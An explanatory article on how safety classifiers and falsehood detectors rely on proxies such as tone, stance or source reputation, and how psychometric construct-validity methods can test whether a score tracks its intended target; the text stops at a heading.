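# Proxy measures in safety classifiers, and when sentiment stands in for falsehood

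## What a safety classifier is trained on, and what it is meant to catch

A safety classifier is a program that assesses whether a piece of text is harmful. Social media companies use these classifiers to sort posts. Companies that run language models use them to check users' messages and the model's replies, and classifiers built for this are usually called guard models. *Detector* is a broader term for any automatic classifier that flags texts or model outputs as harmful, false or deceptive. A monitor is a detector that checks an AI system while it is in use.

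A detector's target is the property it should catch, such as the harmfulness of a sentence. Unlike a person's height, harmfulness can't be measured directly. Social scientists call such a property a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers have to infer from income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest method is to use income alone as a proxy, meaning a property that is easier to measure and is used in place of the target. This method underestimates the status of a rich artist who earns little. Safety classifiers can make similar errors when they rely on a proxy.

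### From labelled texts to a flag

Most safety classifiers are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect texts, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are close to the labels. The model learns whatever patterns in the texts reduce its error, without anyone writing rules for recognizing harmful text.

Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, describe how they built two small Polish classifiers. They defined five categories: hate and aggression, vulgarity, sexual content, crime, and self-harm. More than 1,500 volunteers then rated 6,885 texts, and each text received seven or eight ratings on average. The label was the share of raters who put a text in a category, so a text that two thirds of them found hateful got about 0.66 for hate. Each trained model returns a score between 0 and 1 for every category and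 flags a text in any category where the score passes a threshold, by default 0.5.

Newer guard models put the question in words. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that takes a text or image together with a query such as "Does this content promote violence?". The model assigns a raw number to the answer "yes" and another to the answer "no", and a formula turns the pair into a score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

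With z_yes = 2 and z_no = 0, the score is about 0.88, above the threshold of 0.5. The operator can change the policy by changing the query, but the model's interpretation of the query still comes from about 54 million labelled examples.

### Reading the scores

To test a detector, its builders run it on labelled texts that they kept out of training and count the outcomes. Suppose they have 1,000 such texts, of which 100 carry the label "harmful":

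| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector got right, 935 of 1,000, or 93.5 per cent. A detector that never flagged anything would still reach 90 per cent. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it caught, 80 of 100. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flagged, 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.

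Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, screens 10,000 texts of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of those but also flags 495 harmless texts, so its precision drops to 14 per cent.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so it can be high even for a detector that would produce mostly false alarms when harmful text is rare.

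The Polish project shows how widely these measures can differ. On a test set in which about 45 per cent of the texts were harmful or doubtful, the larger model reached an AUROC of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.79. Wróbel and colleagues also ran several detectors on 3,000 unfiltered user prompts, where harm is much rarer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model from Meta, flagged about 11 per cent of the prompts, and fewer than one in seven of those flags was correct under Llama Guard's own definitions. The smaller Polish model flagged under 3 per cent, and about 78 per cent of its flags were correct. Recall on these prompts is unknown because people checked only the prompts that at least one detector had flagged. Recalibrating the threshold for crime raised the smaller model's precision on ordinary prompts from 67 to 78 per cent, but lowered its recall from 70 to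 56 per cent on a benchmark made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts.

All of these measures compare the detector's output with the label. If the label departs from the harm, the scores will not show it.

### Where a substitution can enter

Measuring a harm takes several steps. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe them using a framework from political science, in which researchers narrow a loose background concept to an explicit definition, build instruments based on that definition, and use them to produce measurements. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A team might choose which groups to cover, decide on patterns to look for, such as likening a group to animals, and have people count the patterns in each text. A colleague could then point out that the list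 contains no slurs. That fault is in the definition, so counting more carefully would not fix it.

To build a detector, developers write a definition of the harm and use it to label examples. The model learns features from those labels and uses the features to compute a score. At any of these steps, an easier target can replace the intended one.

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 safety taxonomies, lists the wording of Llama Guard's categories. The elections category covers "factually incorrect information" about electoral systems and processes, so it explicitly targets falsehood. The specialized advice category covers responses that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice. That wording includes sound advice as well as dangerous advice, so the category uses topic as a proxy for harm.

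A person or a model then has to apply the definition. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained on human judgements of "safe" and "unsafe", with a language model, GPT-4.1, choosing the harm category for each unsafe text. The Shieldstral team had a language model recheck the labels in public datasets and dropped every sample on which it disagreed. This removes many errors, but it also removes samples where the human label was right and the checking model was wrong, so the checking model's blind spots pass into the training data.

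People can also misinterpret the classifier's final score. A hate score of 0.6 from the Polish classifier means that an estimated 60% of volunteers would call the text hateful. A reader could mistake that level of agreement for a measure of how vicious the text is.

### Proxy labels and shortcuts

A proxy can get into a detector in two ways. The builders may choose it as the training label, which makes it a proxy label. Or the label may be sound, but the model may learn a shortcut, which is some other property that happened to correlate with the label in the training data.

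The best-documented proxy label comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm was meant to predict future medical need, but its builders trained it to predict cost because insurance records list costs and have no direct measure of need.

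The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to unequal access to care and to the way the health system treats them. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Enrolling equally sick patients regardless of race would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

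The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its training method was ordinary. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing only the label, to an index that combined health with cost, removed 84 per cent of the bias. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this fault label choice bias, a mismatch between the ideal target and the actual one. They report similar cases in which income was used in place of creditworthiness, and arrests in place of criminality.

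Shortcuts can arise without anyone making such a decision. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned location and ignored shape. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

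Text datasets allow the same kinds of shortcuts. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all tweets mentioning politicians in the TruthSeeker2023 dataset are labeled "false", so a model trained on it can score well by recognizing politicians' names.

The two routes call for different checks. A test set with sound labels exposes a shortcut once it breaks the coincidence the shortcut relies on, as the rearranged stars and moons did. It doesn't expose a proxy label, because the test labels contain the same substitution. To find that, someone has to compare the scores with separate evidence about the target, as psychologists do when they test construct validity.

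### Tone, side, source and truth

The proxies that matter most for detecting misinformation are easy to run together, both with one another and with the target.

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text: positive, negative or neutral. Stance is the side the text takes on a topic or claim. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance as the answer the text's author would give to a proposition. Its example, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", is cheerful in tone but against Trump. A text can also take a side on something it doesn't mention. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) quote a tweet that praises Jeb Bush as the only sane Republican candidate, from which most people would infer an unfavourable view of Donald Trump. They had more than 4,000 tweets labelled for both sentiment and stance, and found that sentiment helps to predict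 stance but is not enough to determine it.

Source reputation is a reliability rating given to a publisher as a whole and applied to each of its articles. A claim is false if it does not fit the facts, whoever makes it. Deception is a speaker's attempt to make others believe something the speaker thinks is untrue, so an honest mistake is false but not deceptive, and a well-chosen true statement can deceive. Harm is the damage that follows, such as an illness, lost savings or a vote not cast.

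Four invented sentences about measles vaccination show how freely these can vary:

| Sentence | Tone | Side on vaccination | Factual claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A single dose of measles vaccine protects everyone who has it, for life." | Calm | For | False |
| "It is a disgrace that measles still kills children when we have had a vaccine since 1963!" | Angry | For | True |
| "The measles vaccine can, rarely, cause a seizure with fever, so we have decided against it." | Calm | Against | True |
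| "Those criminals know the measles vaccine causes autism and they inject our children anyway!" | Angry | Against | False |

A detector that responds to anger flags the second and fourth sentences, one of which is false and the other true, and misses the calm false one. A detector that responds to opposition flags the third and fourth and does no better. Both would seem to work well on a dataset in which most false posts about vaccines are angry and oppose vaccines.

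If a respected newspaper printed any of these sentences, its source reputation would change but its truth would not. Whether the first is deceptive depends on what its writer believes, which a reader can't tell from the words alone. The third is true, but it may be the one that leaves a child unprotected.

### Why builders use proxies anyway

The main reason is that checking a claim takes time, even for an expert, and the text often does not contain enough information to check. No one can verify "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator is meant. When Thibault and colleagues had eight experts review 1,230 claims from 29 misinformation datasets, all eight judged that at least half were impossible to assess without searching for further evidence.

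Wróbel's team left disinformation out of its classifier partly because the relevant facts change and a short snippet often lacks context. For hate, vulgarity and the other categories it kept, volunteers with no special training submitted more than 25,000 ratings in the first week.

Tone takes even less work to label, since a list of positive and negative words can produce a rough sentiment label without a human reader. Publisher ratings may take the least work per article. A single rating of a news site that publishes 50 articles a day labels more than 18,000 articles in a year, and nobody has to read them.

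## How psychometrics tests whether a measure captures its construct

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures attributes such as intelligence and anxiety. Psychologists infer these attributes from test answers, ratings and bodily reactions, and since the 1950s they have developed systematic ways to check those inferences. Like the writer of an anxiety questionnaire, the builder of a falsehood detector can check what a score means only against other imperfect measures. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

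### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. A questionnaire is reliable if people who take it twice get similar scores, and a rating scale is reliable if two raters agree when they use it on the same interview. Random errors, such as a tick in the wrong box, lower reliability, but systematic errors do not. For example, a program that labels every text containing an exclamation mark as false is perfectly consistent but does not measure falsehood.

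Low reliability limits the correlations a validation study can find. Apart from sampling error, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If fact-checkers' ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even an error-free falsehood detector would correlate with them at no more than 0.8.

In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a gratitude score for short online comments stayed stable when they varied details that should not matter. They computed the score in eight ways, by switching between two text encoders and two methods of summarizing the encoder's output, and by keeping or removing capitals and punctuation. Running the same version twice would have revealed little, since a program with fixed parameters usually gives the same text the same score. On 2,000 comments, the intraclass correlation was 0.85,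 which means that roughly 85% of the variation in scores came from the comments rather than the choice of version. Researchers usually count anything above 0.75 as good. The score is therefore stable, but it could still be measuring something other than gratitude.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. By that standard, agreement between two guard models trained on the same labels is mostly evidence of reliability, as is a detector's agreement with held-out labels from the people who labelled its training data.

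### A network of predictions

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outcome everyone agrees the test should predict. This comparison is enough for an employer who wants to know whether a block-stacking test predicts good work. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no adequate criterion. In its main example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation shows that X predicts sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too.

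Further studies can distinguish between these interpretations. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and at 0.55 with how poorly people think while receiving painful electric shocks. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher on X than people without a diagnosis. X hardly correlates with social class, career aims or values, although a measure of ambition should. No single result is conclusive, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

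Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network. The construct gets its meaning from this network, so people who assume different networks can't rely on the same validation. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, a study may convince only one of them that a test measures aggressiveness. Harmfulness has this problem too. Evidence that a detector catches everything in Llama Guard's specialized advice category, including sound advice, would not convince someone who counts only dangerous advice as harmful that the detector measures harmfulness.

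A small nomological network for falsehood might predict that a detector's score will rise when an editor replaces a correct figure in a sentence with a wrong one, but stay level when the editor makes the sentence angrier or a less reputable newspaper prints it. Each failed prediction would point to a particular fault.

The comparison measure can also be inaccurate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. They see no reason to consider that rating a better measure of rigidity than the test. Two measures can also agree too closely. Cronbach and Meehl expected churchgoers to score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but a near-perfect match would have been evidence against the scale, because attendance and attitude are different things. Similarly, a falsehood detector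 whose scores almost exactly matched publishers' reliability ratings would be suspect, because reputable publishers sometimes print errors and disreputable ones often print true statements.

Their paper also shows how to estimate bounds on validity, which is more useful than simply calling a test valid. The square of a correlation is the share of variation two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 36 per cent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the variation.

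### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Convergent evidence shows that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that the score isn't just tracking a different construct that often occurs with the target. Campbell and Fiske argued that a new measure needs both, because a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other things. Their classic example is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and with parts of a general test of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

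Scores also depend on the measurement method. In an early study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected each rater's general impression of a child more than either trait.

A researcher can separate traits from methods by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating every measure with every other. The result is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below uses invented numbers for a set of news texts. Fact-checkers research the claims, other readers rate how negative the tone is, and two classifiers score the same texts. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

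| | Falsehood detector | Negativity classifier | Fact-checkers (falsehood) | Readers (negativity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood detector | (0.95) | | | |
| Negativity classifier | 0.79 | (0.94) | | |
| Fact-checkers (falsehood) | 0.34 | 0.27 | (0.81) | |
| Readers (negativity) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.28 | (0.81) |

The falsehood detector correlates at 0.34 with the fact-checkers' ratings and at 0.73 with the readers' ratings of tone, as we would expect if it detects tone. The correlation with tone is higher even though those ratings come from a different method and concern a different trait. Taken alone, the 0.34 would be modest convergent evidence, and it would be statistically significant with enough texts. The correlation of 0.79 between the two classifiers also suggests that the falsehood detector measures tone, though some of it could come from shared method, for instance if both learned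 from the same kind of text. The human ratings of falsehood and negativity correlate at only 0.28, so people can distinguish the two in these texts, while the classifiers barely do.

A detector that really followed falsehood might correlate at 0.69 with the fact-checkers, 0.28 with the readers' tone ratings and 0.37 with the negativity classifier. Its correlation with tone does not need to be zero, because the false texts in this sample are somewhat more negative than the true ones. Partial correlation makes the comparison sharper by removing whatever the readers' tone ratings can account for. For the suspect detector it gives

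(0.34 − 0.73 × 0.28) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.28²)) ≈ 0.21

and for the sound one about 0.66.

These figures depend on the choice of texts. In this invented example, the suspect detector's score is 0.78 times tone plus 0.10 times falsehood plus noise, and tone and falsehood correlate at 0.35. If they correlated at 0.85, the same detector would agree with the fact-checkers at 0.66, nearly as well as the sound one, so high agreement alone does not show that a detector measures falsehood. On a crossed test set, in which tone and truth vary independently, its agreement would fall to 0.09.

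### What a score leaves out, what it lets in, and how people use it

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes the two general ways a measure can go wrong, summarizing an account Messick first set out at length in a 1989 handbook chapter. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure misses parts of the construct, as when a mathematics test has no geometry. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct causes differences in score. For example, long, wordy problems on a mathematics test lower the scores of children who calculate well but read slowly.

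A falsehood detector that relies on tone leaves out some kinds of falsehood and also picks up irrelevant variance, and these faults call for different checks. To find the omissions, evaluators have to list the kinds of falsehood the detector should cover and confirm that the test set contains each one. Irrelevant variance tends to show up as false alarms that cluster on particular topics, dialects or writing styles.

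Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about its validity, but he held that unequal or harmful outcomes count against validity only when they result from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. Later discussions often omit this restriction. Suppose a platform's detector removes more posts from one political group than from another. The difference does not show that the detector is invalid if members of that group post more false claims, but it does if they only write more heatedly.

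From 1992 onwards, the American psychometrician Michael Kane proposed that researchers write out the whole argument from an observed performance to a decision and then test its weakest steps. For a falsehood detector, the argument runs from a text to a score, from scores on the test set to scores on similar texts, from those scores to a claim about truth, and from that claim to an action such as deleting a post. Good results on a representative test set support the step to similar texts, but they don't support the step to a claim about truth if the test labels are publisher ratings.

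On Kane's account, the evidence a classifier's builders need depends on how they plan to use it. If a platform sends flagged posts to fact-checkers, the builders mainly have to show that false claims are more common among flagged posts than among the rest. If the platform deletes flagged posts automatically, they have to show that few of the deleted posts are true and that the errors do not fall mostly on one kind of writer.

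### The polygraph

The polygraph is the best-known attempt to detect lies through a proxy. An examiner asks questions while the machine records heart rate and other bodily processes, then infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence for it.

A polygraph can detect lying only if lying produces a distinctive psychological state, that state changes the body, the instrument records the change, and the scoring picks out the part that comes from lying. The first assumption is weak. Fear of being judged a liar affects heart rate, but truthful people feel that fear too, and some are anxious about the test itself. The Council found evidence that truthful people from stigmatized groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, may react as examiners expect liars to. In Messick's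 terms, these reactions are construct-irrelevant variance. Liars can also consciously alter every signal the polygraph records.

Based on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, the Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It declined to extend that finding to the screening of government employees, where the questions are general and don't concern a particular incident.

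The Council's reasoning applies to any detector. Accuracy data show that a test works for people and conditions like those studied. Security screening most needs to catch spies, but researchers cannot easily run systematic tests on them. Confidence that the polygraph would catch spies therefore has to rest on a well-supported theory of how lying affects the readings, and the Council found no such theory.

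It also calculated the results of screening with an accuracy index of 0.90, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.90, which it considered unrealistically high. Among 10,000 employees including 10 spies, a threshold that catches 8 of the spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that fails only 39 loyal employees lets 8 of the 10 spies pass.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Messick and Kane treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted or used, and as a matter of degree. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argue that researchers should spend less time correlating tests with one another and more time studying how the attribute produces the score. On this view, a mercury thermometer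 is valid because heat makes mercury expand, even if nobody has ever compared it with another thermometer.

This condition is hard for a falsehood detector to meet, because facts outside the text make a claim true or false. If a single dose of measles vaccine did protect everyone for life, a sentence claiming so would be true with no change in wording. A classifier that responds only to style would still give it the same score, because the truth of the claim has no effect on its output. Truth might affect the score indirectly if people who invent stories tend to write more emotionally than people who report true ones, but then the classifier measures a habit of those writers. A detector that looks up evidence, or one built on a language model that has learned the relevant facts, could meet the condition, because its output depends on a record of what is true.

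Harmfulness may not be a single attribute. Guard models combine hate, crime, self-harm and other categories under one label, much as doctors add up five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score. The five signs do not need to correlate, and no single underlying property has to cause them. In Borsboom and colleagues' view, a test might be valid for hate or for incitement to self-harm, while no test could be valid for "harmfulness". Cronbach and Meehl's approach would allow the combined construct as long as predictions based on it were confirmed.

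Correlational studies may not be able to settle which kind of construct a researcher has. A single trait that causes all the answers, a useful composite and a fiction can all look alike on the standard statistical checks. Brauer, Day and Graham (2026), in *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, examined survey measures of self-control from 30 countries. Their evidence ruled out the first possibility but could not distinguish between the other two. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compared three frameworks for benchmarks of language-model abilities and favored Cronbach and Meehl's.

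For detectors of falsehood, the dispute matters less in practice than in theory. Both sides have reason to run the same experiment, varying the truth of a claim while keeping its tone and source fixed, then varying the tone while keeping the claim fixed. Cronbach and Meehl would treat the result as a test of one prediction among many, whereas for Borsboom and colleagues, validity depends mostly on whether the score responds to the truth.

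### People and texts

One objection is that psychometrics measures people, while detectors measure texts. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", which does not fit a news article, since an article is not a person and takes no test.

The statistical part of the framework requires a set of subjects, which need not be people, that differ from one another, and several measures of each. Campbell and Fiske applied their matrix to a study of animals, in which hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87. That was about as high as the reliability of either measure, so the wheel did not distinguish hunger from thirst.

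Other parts of psychometrics are harder to apply to text classifiers. Psychologists can try to sample from a population that exists independently of them, such as ten-year-olds in one country. The builders of a text dataset decide how many angry falsehoods and calm truths go into it, so a correlation between tone and falsehood may result from their choices. Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, describes a related problem in research that scores old texts to measure the psychology of people in the past. The steps that make the texts scoreable also limit the evidence researchers can use to judge the scores. Builders who collect, label and test within one dataset face the same circularity, so they need evidence from outside that dataset.

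Texts also have an advantage over people, because an editor can change a sentence's tone in a minute without changing its claim, whereas no one can change only a person's social class. The objection largely doesn't apply to deception, because deception is an attribute of a speaker, and what the speaker says corresponds to the test performance.

### Construct validity in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to fairness researchers in computer science. They split construct validity into seven checks. A measure should look plausible to people who know the subject (face validity) and cover all relevant aspects of the construct (content validity). It should agree with other measures of the construct (convergent validity) and be distinct from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). It should predict related outcomes (predictive validity) and support established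 hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). Researchers should also examine the effects of using it (consequential validity).

Few builders of benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, run such checks in full. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conference series and had 29 experts review 445 that introduced a benchmark. About 78 per cent of the 445 defined the construct to be measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35 per cent compared results with those of similar benchmarks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent. On 46 papers that two people coded, their agreement corrected for chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

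Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks as often having contested targets, such as harmlessness. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' published data are in the safety category. Four of the nine did not define the phenomenon they were meant to measure, and eight did not report how well people do on the same task. Among all 445, about a fifth lacked a definition and two thirds lacked a human comparison. Nine benchmarks are too few for a firm comparison, but the safety benchmarks had both omissions more often.

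Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to benchmark results. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the models' rankings. Rankings on reasoning or knowledge benchmarks usually agreed. Rankings on benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe content, as a guard model does) often did not, and many of the correlations were near or below zero. A model that does well on one safety detection benchmark may therefore do badly on another. The benchmarks may cover different harms under one name, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that they are badly made.

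A shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. BBQ, a widely reported benchmark of social bias, also failed to separate bias from reasoning ability. A typical item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased.

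Li and colleagues apply similar tests to scores computed from text. They note that an encoder mixes the construct with topic, style and length. For encoders trained without labels, they argue that one cannot tell from the data which direction in the encoder's space represents the construct, because under common assumptions rotating the hidden factors fits the data equally well. Labels remove this ambiguity, but only by tying the score to whatever the labels measure.

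Their remedy begins with a regression that predicts the score from nuisance properties, meaning those that should not affect it. The researcher then checks whether adding the score to those properties improves predictions of human labels. For the gratitude score, text length and punctuation explained about 2 per cent of the variation, and topic explained 78 per cent. Adding the score to the nuisance properties raised the AUROC for predicting human labels only slightly, from 0.966 to 0.983. The 78 per cent is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues derived "topic" from word frequencies, so words such as "thanks" probably count as topic, although they are also good evidence of gratitude. The test therefore depends on how well the researcher separates nuisance properties from the construct. The score also counted as grateful a sarcastic comment that both thanked and insulted someone, which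 is a clearer sign of a problem.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts such as bias. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability, one gave full convergent evidence, and none fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance properties. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists themselves follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

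## Why a detector that predicts its proxy well can still miss its target

A builder who has never compared a detector with its target can infer that the score follows the target only if the score follows the proxy closely enough and the proxy follows the target closely enough. If either relationship is too weak, the score may not follow the target, even when the detector predicts its proxy very well.

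### Correlations do not chain

Suppose a falsehood detector's score correlates at 0.9 with negative tone, and negative tone correlates at 0.4 with falsehood. Two positive correlations do not guarantee a third, as Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, point out. To see why, rescale all three quantities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split the score and falsehood into a part that follows tone and a remainder that doesn't:

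score = 0.9 × tone + 0.44 × (remainder of the score)

falsehood = 0.4 × tone + 0.92 × (remainder of falsehood)

The weights on the remainders are √(1 − 0.9²) and √(1 − 0.4²), which keep each standard deviation at 1. Tone contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the correlation between score and falsehood. The remainders contribute 0.44 × 0.92, or about 0.40, times their own correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The total therefore lies between −0.04 and 0.76. In general, if score and proxy correlate at a, and proxy and target at b, then score and target correlate somewhere within

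ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The remainder of the score reflects whatever the detector responds to besides tone. If that is random noise, the remainders are uncorrelated and the detector's correlation with falsehood is 0.36. The correlation is higher if the detector also recognizes some false claims. It is lower if, say, the detector gives low scores to posts full of statistics and liars tend to use statistics. The essay *when is correlation transitive* proves that both ends of the range can occur, and that the product ab is the average value to expect when nothing else is known about the three quantities.

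Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, explains the same thing with angles. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so a correlation of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees and 0.4 is an angle of 66. If the arrow for tone lies between the arrows for the detector and falsehood, those two are 92 degrees apart, slightly more than a right angle, so their correlation is just below zero. If they both lie on the same side of tone, they are about 41 degrees apart.

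Suppose a detector's score correlates with tone at a = 0.9, and tone correlates with falsehood at b = 0.4. When a and b are both positive, the score is certain to correlate positively with falsehood only if a² + b² exceeds 1, and here the sum is 0.97. With a at 0.9, b would have to exceed about 0.44 before the builder could be sure that the detector does better than chance.

As the detector fits the proxy more closely, the range of its possible correlations with falsehood narrows from both ends. At a = 0.99 the range is 0.27 to 0.53, and at a = 1 the detector measures only tone, so its correlation with falsehood is exactly 0.40. A perfect falsehood detector would also correlate with tone at only 0.40, so this detector's correlation of 0.9 with tone is already discriminant evidence against it.

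### The same limits for yes/no labels

The limits are easier to derive for detectors that answer yes or no, as most do. Let a and b now stand for rates of agreement. Suppose that on 1,000 articles a detector agrees with the publishers' reliability ratings 95 per cent of the time, and the ratings agree with a fact-checker's verdicts 75 per cent of the time. The detector disagrees with the ratings on 50 articles, and the ratings disagree with the fact-checker on 250.

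With only two possible labels, two departures on the same article cancel out. If the 50 and the 250 don't overlap, the detector disagrees with the fact-checker on 300 articles and agrees on 70 per cent. If all 50 fall among the 250, it disagrees on 200 and agrees on 80 per cent. In general, agreement with the target lies between

a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|

*Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) includes the rule that two sets of labels never disagree more often than the sum of their rates of disagreement with a third set. If the detector's disagreements with the proxy were independent of the proxy's disagreements with the fact-checker, the detector would agree with the fact-checker on 72.5 per cent of articles. They may not be independent, and *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower limits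 on a classifier's true error for that case.

A floor of 70 per cent agreement is weak evidence that a detector catches falsehoods, because agreement here is the same as accuracy, and a detector that never flags anything can exceed 70 per cent when falsehood is rare.

### A tone detector that makes no mistakes about tone

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 posts are false, and 70 per cent of the false posts and 40 per cent of the true ones are negative in tone. A detector that recognizes negative tone perfectly and flags every negative post would flag 70 false posts and 360 true ones. Its precision in detecting falsehood would be 70 out of 430, or 16 per cent. Negativity is more common among the false posts, but precision is low because there are nine times as many true posts.

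Now suppose the false posts become as calm as the true ones, so that only 40 per cent of them are negative. The detector is unchanged and still classifies every post's tone correctly, but it now flags 40 false posts and 360 true ones. Its recall has fallen from 70 to 40 per cent, and its precision is 10 per cent. That precision equals the base rate, so the platform could do as well by flagging posts at random.

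A platform that only counts flags would see them drop from 430 to 400. It would see the same drop if every false post had been replaced by a true one, since 40 per cent of 1,000 true posts is 400. To tell these two situations apart, someone has to check some of the posts for accuracy.

### Proxy drift

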